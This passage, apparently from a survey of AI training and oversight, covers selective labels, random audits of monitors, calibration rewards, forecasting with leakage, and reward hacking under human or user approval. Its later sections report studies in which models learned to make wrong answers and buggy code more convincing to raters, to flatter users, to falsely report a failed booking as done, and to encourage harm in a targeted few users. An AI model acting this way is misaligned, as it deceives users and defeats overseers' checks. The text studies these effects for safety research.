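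The same differences can improve an algorithm as well as test it. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* used the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes. The corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately. They also removed a form of racial discrimination that arose when white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct had systematically different records.

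A randomised trial can show how an AI system's advice changes the mistakes people make, even when some outcomes are never seen. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains this result, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, for trials in which some human decision-makers get the advice and others don't. Suppose each group of loan officers receives 1,000 applications. Officers without advice approve 600 loans, of which 540 are repaid and 60 default. Officers with advice approve 650, of which 588 are repaid and 62 default. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 applicants in each group would have repaid, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both. The officers with advice must therefore have turned away about 48 fewer good borrowers, which the lender can weigh against the two extra defaults.

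This works only if each outcome depends on the decision about that case, and not on how the officer reached it or on what happened to other applicants. It also measures the AI system only as an adviser. A lender that wants to replace its officers with the AI system also needs to know whether the AI is right to accept applicants whom the officers rejected, which is hard to check. D'Amour met this problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company's repayment records made it easy to check the AI's judgment where it was stricter than the loan officers, but there were no records where it was more lenient, because those loans were never made.

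The trial can still narrow down the answer. Suppose the AI would accept 5 percent of all applicants whom the officers turned away, and the lender counts a default and a wrongly rejected borrower as equally bad. The error rate would rise by 5 points if all of those applicants defaulted and fall by 5 points if they all repaid, so with a single group of officers the range is 10 points wide. Combining data from two groups of officers with different habits narrows the range, because each group reveals some outcomes that the other does not. To get a single figure without more data, researchers have to make stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes, among other things, that the records contain everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome. This is doubtful in court, where a judge who meets the defendant may notice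 things that the records leave out.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead account for the uncertainty during training, using the real outcome for each accepted case and something close to the worst plausible outcome for each rejected one. The possible error in each round of retraining grows with the share of cases rejected and the uncertainty about them. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome available. Its guarantee is weakest for kinds of cases that have never been accepted, where the model most needs correcting.

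Decision-makers can get the missing information by accepting a random sample of the cases they would normally reject. A lender that approved 100 randomly chosen applicants from this group would learn the group's repayment rate to within about 10 percentage points. But it would lose money on those who default, and a court could not ethically release dangerous defendants just to improve its statistics.

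### AI systems that choose what they learn from

In the training described so far, the verifier scores every answer the policy produces. Companies also train on logs from systems already in use, which usually record only whether the system's actual choice worked. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) simulated such logs with classification tasks, where the log revealed the correct label if the logged choice was right but ruled out only the chosen label if it was wrong.

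Training only on the successes did worse than ordinary training on fewer labels. The 5,000 logged decisions yielded 3,342 correct labels, and training on those reached a score of 0.905. Ordinary training reached 0.924 with 1,800 labels that did not depend on what the logging system got right. The successes probably contained too many easy cases. Using the failures as well gave better results than discarding them, but still worse results than training on full labels, however many decisions the log contained. The simulated errors were simpler than real ones, and the success-only method had one training run in each setting.

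The selection is more severe if an AI system decides which actions to try. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers an agent with a fast component that screens possible actions before a slower one carries them out. The chance that an action appears in the screener's training data is proportional to

(how often the agent considers the action) × (the chance that the screener lets it through)

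If the screener wrongly gives an action a low score, the agent never tries it and the score stays wrong. The paper's solution is to give every action some minimum chance of going ahead. Randomizing only among actions that pass the screener's threshold would not work, because the actions below it would still have no chance.

The clearest working example of partly seen outcomes comes from content review. In *PinSieve*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that Pinterest uses to find low-quality images and text among items that simpler filters could not settle. The model automatically passes items with low scores and sends the rest to human reviewers, so people check nearly everything it flags and almost nothing it passes. Gao and colleagues warn that retraining on this feedback alone can amplify the model's blind spots. The model also passes 42 percent of these items, compared with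 about 20 percent for its predecessor, which saves review work but leaves many more items largely unchecked.

Pinterest therefore audits a random sample of the passed items and records the probability with which it chose each one. Suppose the model passes 10,000 items, and auditors check 200 of them and find 3 bad ones. Each gets a weight of 50 because auditors checked one item in 50, so the model probably missed about 150. If reviewers found 850 bad items among those the model flagged, the miss rate is 150 out of 1,000, or 15 percent. Counting only the known cases would give 3 misses out of 853, or about 0.4 percent. Using this method, Gao and colleagues estimated the real system's miss rate at 13.18 percent, slightly lower than its predecessor's. They cap the largest weights so that a few rare finds don't dominate the result. This makes the estimate steadier but can bias it, typically by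 undercounting misses where audits are rarest.

An overseer who investigates only the AI outputs that a monitor flags is in the position Pinterest's reviewers would be in without the audits. The overseer learns how often the monitor raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses bad work. Making the monitor more lenient after each false alarm would reduce false alarms, but it could also let through more bad work that the overseer never sees. Investigating a random sample of unflagged outputs would show whether this was happening and give the overseer examples of failures that looked fine.

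Developers face a similar problem when they treat the absence of known incidents as evidence that a system is safe. All three of Einhorn and Hogarth's factors can produce a clean record. Most tasks may be easy, the developers may have allowed only low-risk work, and users may quietly fix the system's mistakes before they cause harm. Loosening the restrictions because of this record would then remove some of the reasons for it.

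People also tend to underweight rare events when they learn from experience. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) discusses the common explanation that people rely on a small sample of their past experiences. Someone who goes by the last 20 uses of a system that fails 1 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of remembering no failures. Studies of individual choices suggest instead that a minority of people are strongly short-sighted. Either tendency could lead a developer to dismiss a risk that has not yet appeared.

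How much a clean record proves depends on how many failures would have come to light. If a system has had n independent uses with no known failures, and people notice a share d of failures, then with about 95 percent confidence

failure rate < 3 ÷ (n × d)

After 10,000 uses with no known failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 if people notice every failure. If they notice only one in twenty, it could be as high as 60 in 10,000. A thorough audit of a random sample catches nearly every failure in the outputs it covers. If an audit of 1,000 outputs found no failures, the upper bound would be about 30 in 10,000, half the bound from all 10,000 uses with poor detection.

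### What an audit costs

Audits become expensive when failures are rare. The same formula gives the number of outputs an auditor must check for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure:

| Failure rate | Audits needed | Time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 150,000 hours |

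The last row represents more than 80 years of full-time work for one reviewer. Finding a single failure also gives only a rough idea of the rate. In the Pinterest-style example, the estimate of 150 missed items was based on three finds, and chance alone typically shifts a count of three by more than half in either direction.

Auditors can get by with fewer checks if they check suspicious outputs more often, as long as every output has some chance of being checked and they record that chance. Suppose they check one in ten outputs that look risky and one in a thousand of the rest. They will find most kinds of failure sooner, but each bad output they find in the second group will count as a thousand when they estimate the total. If the most serious failures look ordinary, this method won't reduce the number of checks by much.

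Mistakes by the auditors also matter more as failures become rarer. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is bad and auditors wrongly flag 1 percent of good ones, then checking 10,000 outputs will turn up about 10 real failures and 100 false alarms. Rechecking those 110 takes fairly little work, but it is harder to correct for failures that the auditors can't recognise, since a larger sample will not reveal them. Even carefully prepared reference answers contain errors. In the logged-decisions study, checks found problems with 12 to 14 percent of the labels sampled from a set of banking questions and 32 to 40 percent of those from a set about emotions.

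When failures can be severe, allowing blocked actions is much riskier than inspecting work that would go ahead anyway. Inspecting a random sample of outputs that were already going to be used takes time but adds no danger, and it may prevent harm. Learning whether a monitor blocks too much requires allowing some of the blocked actions, which may have been blocked for good reason. Suppose a monitor blocks 10,000 of an agent's actions a year, and 1 percent of them would each cause a million dollars of damage. Allowing a random 1 percent of the blocked actions means carrying out 100 of them, with an expected loss of a million dollars. That might be worthwhile if the monitor is stopping a great deal of valuable work. If a single failure could cause irreversible harm, allowing blocked actions at random is not a reasonable way to learn, and the overseer has to accept not knowing how many of them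 were safe.

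## Rewards that teach a model how sure to be

Overseers need calibrated confidence from a model to decide which of its outputs to check. The usual reward in RLVR is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately. Suppose its best answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 on average and saying "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess, and would still favour it if the chance were 1 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that influential evaluations often mark answers the same way, so they reward bluffing too.

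A reward for correctness also ignores any confidence the model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, sometimes with one or both paragraphs removed. After training with right-or-wrong rewards, the model answered 63.0 percent of the test questions correctly but had an expected calibration error of 0.37. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. The model would have had the same error if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

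### Rewarding a model for not answering

One remedy is to score a wrong answer lower than an abstention. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a marking scheme of this kind, by Kalai and colleagues, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If t is 75 percent, a wrong answer earns −3. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right then earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.8 on average, so the model does better to abstain.

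*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a model the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for answering correctly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model abstained 55.2 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. Per 1,000 questions, it gave about 40 fewer right answers and about 500 fewer wrong ones. But a model that always said "I don't know" would have earned the full reward every time, so the reward alone can't explain why this model still attempted the rest. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate values reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

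These schemes require the developer to decide how cautious the model should be before knowing how people will use its answers. Someone settling a bet can act on a 60 percent chance that an answer is right, which would be far too low for someone choosing a drug dose. A calibrated probability lets each person apply their own threshold.

### The Brier score

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It penalises a forecast by the squared distance between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p, the average penalty is

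p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 1 gives an average penalty of 0.70, because the forecaster receives the full penalty of 1 in seven cases out of ten. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.25.

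The Brier score alone is not enough if the model also chooses the answer, because the model can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, report zero confidence in it, and receive no penalty. When Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

Damani and colleagues therefore add the two rewards together. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

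reward = c − (q − c)²

A calibrated model earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average for an answer with probability p of being right. This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An answer with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, more than the zero for a deliberate mistake. The model therefore still benefits from guessing, and it earns the most when it reports its low confidence.

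The balance between the terms matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, a calibrated model earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever the chance of being right is below 50 percent. The model then does better to give up on those questions. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. When added to the correctness reward at full weight, it makes giving up worthwhile below about 65 percent. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to do this, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence:

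| Reward | Accuracy, easy HotpotQA questions | Accuracy, hard HotpotQA questions | Accuracy, easy DeepMath problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The HotpotQA questions had some of their source paragraphs removed, as in the experiment by Damani and colleagues. On a third dataset, BigMath, the double Brier penalty did almost no harm, even on problems the model got right only a third of the time. The formula gives the point at which giving up earns more reward than trying, but it doesn't predict whether the model will learn to give up in a particular training run.

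Damani and colleagues used the balanced reward to cut the calibration error on their HotpotQA questions from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. Prompting the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

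A model that gives one answer with one confidence figure still leaves out the alternatives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be plausible, the model's sets of three answers included more of the correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. However, its first choice was right in 43 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the single-answer model.

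### Forecasting real events

Forecasting is the best test of these rewards because the answer comes from events rather than a grader. The model doesn't choose the event, so it can't deliberately give a wrong answer, and a proper scoring rule can be the whole reward.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a date before betting was due to close, showed the model news headlines from before that date, and rewarded its forecast with the negative Brier score. Their best version trained on another 100,000 machine-written questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. They tested it on 1,265 later questions from the market:

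| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, then a leading model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The trained model beat o1, which was probably many times larger, but was still well behind the market.

The team had to change the training algorithm to get this result. Group-relative training divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which can undo the incentive to be honest. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance, and half of a group's forecasts say 80 percent while the other half say 100. If the event happens, the certain forecasts score only 0.04 higher than the honest ones. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 lower, so the honest forecasts score higher on average. Dividing by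 the spread turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. The certain forecasts now get +1 four times out of five and −1 the fifth time, for an average advantage of +0.6.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traced this kind of overconfidence to the division and found that forecasts were calibrated without it. In the Polymarket experiment, a model trained with the division put 39.3 percent of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. A model trained without it put 7.9 percent there. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the distortion can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming the model is always too sure.

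In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 training questions from news reports and rewarded Qwen3-32B with the log score. On 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Before training, the model was barely better than a forecaster who always said 50 percent. Afterwards, it also beat a Qwen model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score only to 0.239.

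A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news to decide how the generated questions had turned out. It never saw the forecasts, so most of its mistakes should act as noise. But the forecasting model could learn to match a consistent pattern in Gemini's answers, such as answering "no" whenever the news didn't report an outcome.

### How the choice of scoring rule changes forecasts

All proper scoring rules reward the same honest forecast, but they penalise other forecasts differently. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10 percent chance, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the log penalty is 2.3. If the forecast was 1 percent, the Brier penalty rises to 0.98, while the log penalty doubles to 4.6. A model learns from such differences among its own imperfect forecasts, so the choice of rule can affect what it learns.

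Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with five such rules on the same 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. The results for three of the rules show the range:

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
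| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Rule concentrated near 50 percent | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. The rule in the last row hardly distinguishes a 5 percent forecast from a 15 percent one. Only 28.5 percent of the test events happened, so many good forecasts would have been low, which may be why calibration improved so little. The log and Brier versions had almost equal Brier scores but different kinds of error. The log version's forecasts were less noisy, which is useful to someone acting on a single forecast, while the Brier version's contained more information about the outcomes. This difference persisted when the team repeated those two conditions with three random seeds, but the small differences in overall scores did not reliably persist.

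Forecasting 28.5 percent every time would give a Brier score of 0.204 on this test, and the trained models did clearly better. But ranking accuracy rose by less than 3 points, so much of the improvement probably came from better-calibrated probabilities, and less from getting better at telling which events would happen.

### Using events that have already happened

These experiments avoided the long wait for outcomes by using past events. A developer takes a question from last January, hides everything published since then, and scores the model's forecast immediately. Thousands of forecasts of events weeks or months ahead can then fit into a few days of training. The method works only if the model has no other way to know the outcome, so the events should come after the model's original training data ends. A newer model therefore starts with fewer usable questions.

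*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that a model may recall an event from its training data while appearing to predict it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that the outcome can leak even if the question never appeared in that data, because later documents about related developments can carry the same information.

Search tools leak too. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71 percent, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41 percent, a page directly revealed the answer. Site owners had updated old pages, for example, or the listed dates were wrong. A model's Brier score improved from 0.24 with leak-free documents to 0.10 with seriously leaky ones. That improvement is about twice the gain from training in *Future-as-Label* and several times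 the gain in each of the other experiments above, so a modest leak could account for an apparent success.

The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose a developer in June collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before December?" Those questions almost certainly resolved early because the event happened, so "yes" is a safe guess. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions whose every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The Polymarket team followed a similar rule for its test set and had another model search the news for leaks. The team also showed each training question only once, because by a second pass the model had in effect already learned what happened.

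In a test, leaked answers make a forecaster look better than it is. In training they can do lasting harm, because the reward then favours finding the answer in a document and reporting near certainty. A model could carry that habit into real forecasts, where an article that states an outcome with certainty may be wrong. Frozen collections of dated web pages reduce the risk of leaks, and a final test on events that haven't happened yet removes it, though this means waiting for the outcomes.

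### How little one event can teach

Even a clear outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster gives it 70 percent while another gives it 60. The worse forecast gets the better Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is three times out of ten. By the earlier sample-size formula, it would take about 660 independent events to tell the two forecasters apart reliably.

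Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how this noise affects training. He took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. The model had to give the answer, but its reward depended on a single simulated coin flip weighted to that chance. In one run, the model learned nearly as well as it did when trained on the true answers. In another, with different coin flips, it did little better than a model rewarded only for its format.

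For real events, Levy replaced outcomes with market prices, which are less noisy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then came closer to the prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But the test measured agreement with the same kind of price the model had trained on, so it doesn't show which model predicted events better. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that prices can reflect herding and thin trading. A model that learns to match prices will also learn the errors these cause.

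A larger problem is that the reward doesn't depend on why the model chose its number. If an unlikely event happens, the attempts that gave it the highest probability get the most reward, and training reinforces all the reasoning in them, however poor, because credit assignment within an attempt is so crude. Xu and colleagues warn that this can encourage arguments that explain the known result instead of beliefs that the evidence supported at the time. Over many events, training should penalize bad arguments more often than it rewards them, but it takes 660 events to settle a difference of 10 points, which is a lot for any one kind of argument. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also notes that a lucky guess can be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong.

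Good predictions can also come without usable reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which of two research ideas would do better. In one run, rewards for correct predictions mostly restored accuracy, but the model stopped reasoning partway through training and repeated a few sentences before each prediction. The reasoning stayed coherent in some runs that began with worked examples of reasoning. Training on outcomes therefore may not produce an argument that an overseer can check.

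### Comparisons that distort accurate probabilities

When outcomes are hard to score directly, developers often train on comparisons between two options, as in RLHF. They usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that option i beats option j with probability pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ). The fitted values of pᵢ can be badly wrong as estimates of the chances of events, even when every comparison is truthful.

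Suppose a pushed cube ends up on the left of a table half the time and on the right the other half. A truthful judge sees where it went and says which of two descriptions is closer. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the cube went right, and beats "right" whenever it went left, so it wins half of its comparisons against each. "Left" and "right" also split their comparisons evenly. The only probabilities that fit these results are one third each, even though the cube never ends up in the middle.

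*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of about this size in a simulated robot task. A small language model predicted what would happen when the robot pushed a cube past an object it must not touch. At the start, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident on new layouts were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points. Training on truthful comparisons moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation it was predicting. More comparisons did not help, because this kind of training itself produces the distortion. A method that took account of the judge's rule learned from the same comparisons with almost no distortion.

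The model still picked the most likely outcome about as often as before, so a test of its top choice would have missed the change. But with the original safety threshold, the share of cases in which it wrongly held back a safe push rose from 1.7 to about 13 percent. Resetting the threshold fixed this, but doing so requires the true outcomes that the comparisons were meant to replace. Some of the misplaced probability was on physically impossible accidents. Without those, about 29 points of distortion remained, but the practical effect was small. The study used one small model and one task, and did not include the drift penalty that developers often use. It is strong evidence that accurate comparisons don't guarantee accurate probabilities, but weaker evidence about how large the error is in commercial systems.

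### Calibration on new kinds of question

The most important practical question is whether a model that has learned to be calibrated on one kind of question stays calibrated on others. Damani and colleagues took the models they had trained on HotpotQA and tested them on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| Training | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other questions |
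|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, while the right-or-wrong reward made it worse. But the model's calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still 0.21, seven times its error on familiar ones. It was still overconfident, and when it gave several answers that could not all be right, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100 percent. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

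Calibration held up better in *Future-as-Label*, where the error was 0.06 on generated questions and 0.10 on those from Metaculus. But both sets were yes-or-no questions about events in the news, so the change was much smaller than going from trivia to mathematics. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions as an open problem.

An overseer should therefore test a model's stated confidence again on each new kind of work. If a model is overconfident by 21 points on average, about 45 answers with known outcomes are enough to detect this reliably. Collecting that many takes little effort when someone can eventually check the answers, but the test doesn't help with work whose outcomes nobody will see for years.

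## Human approval as a reward

Outcomes can take months to observe, so developers often have people judge a model's output right away, as in RLHF. Approval arrives within minutes, but it rewards the model for seeming right, which is the same as being right only when raters can tell the difference.

The formula for a verifier's average reward, ca + (1 − c)b, also gives the approval rate from human raters if a and b are the shares of right and wrong answers they approve and c is still the share of answers that are right. When a verifier's errors are random, a and b stay fixed, so the policy can earn more reward only by being right more often. A policy trained on approval can also raise b by making its wrong answers more convincing. If half of its answers are right and raters approve 70 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, a 10-point gain in accuracy adds 3 points of approval,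 while a 10-point rise in b adds 5. An increase in b raises approval more than an equal increase in accuracy whenever 1 − c is greater than a − b, so the danger is greatest on hard questions that raters judge poorly. The result of training also depends on which of the two the policy can improve more easily.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs for difficult problems, which had an average of 34 tests each. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten engineering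 and computing students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The team designed the training rewards to approximate the judgments of such raters. For the questions, it used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, a pilot study found that raters wrote only about 2.4 simple tests each, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

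| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. About two thirds of the programs were wrong, so the rise in mistaken approvals would alone account for roughly 12 of the 14 points by which approval rose. The raters were no less careful with the programs written after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more errors.

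The model's wrong answers had changed in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Before RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it invented were more believable. Its programs had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, but they were also more tangled, so raters gave up reading them and relied on a few tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its clear layout made the bug easy to find.

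As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the known answers and the full test suites. Correctness rose, and raters accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imitation rewards. On the questions, this was partly because the training did not reward the explanations, which were so unconvincing that raters often answered "unsure". On the programs, raters became both more confident and better calibrated. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from flaws in the imitation rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

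### How much of the result holds up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning of it, which was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The policy therefore had little to learn except how to sound right, since it usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it.

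They then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena version, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

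In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original team replies that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to read it, and that common training tools also cut long texts. Real raters do skip long documents, but few developers would knowingly train a policy on questions it has no way to answer. The question-answering result is therefore good evidence of what can happen when nobody can check the work, but not of what RLHF usually does.

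The programming result is stronger. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics think this probably doesn't explain most of the effect. The size of the effect is uncertain because it was measured with only ten raters and one small model.

### Ratings from users

Companies can also train on their own users' reactions, which cost almost nothing and arrive within seconds. These reactions are a weaker signal than a paid rater's verdict because users have no instructions, mostly don't check what they read, and usually react before they have acted on the answer. Users also rate very few answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that only about 0.1 percent of the company's chatbot messages received a heart.

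OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o partly because of the effects of rewarding user approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update to what was then its main ChatGPT model, which finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

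The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead because of the positive user signals. By Sunday, two days after the rollout, the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so any flaw in those ratings would have made the update look better in both. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

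Han and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it to train otherwise identical chatbots, giving it no weight, a small weight or a larger weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each chatbot on about a million real prompts. The larger weight increased hearts by 28 percent but lowered the helpfulness score by 16 percent, while the smaller weight increased hearts by 9.7 percent and lowered helpfulness by 4 percent. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and the chatbots learned to say goodbye more often. With the larger weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. The helpfulness score was a prediction of what paid raters would prefer, so the experiment shows that one kind of approval can rise while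 another falls, but it doesn't show how many users were worse off.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied more harmful cases with simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned during training to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would find out that the booking had failed only after giving the good rating.

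In a therapy setting, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for doing so, even when they made up only 2 percent of users, while treating the others appropriately. A developer who sampled conversations at random would therefore see few signs of the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed it. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the policy usually has no information about which rater will judge its answer.

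Filtering the training data helped in some settings but backfired in others. When a second model removed conversations that it judged harmful, the booking chatbot stopped falsely reporting success but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. These experiments had no real users, so they show what a model can learn when some people reward bad behaviour, but they don't measure how many people do so.

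In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users might be forming distorted beliefs or handing over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on these ratings alone would probably lead to more such conversations.

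### Rating after simulated consequences

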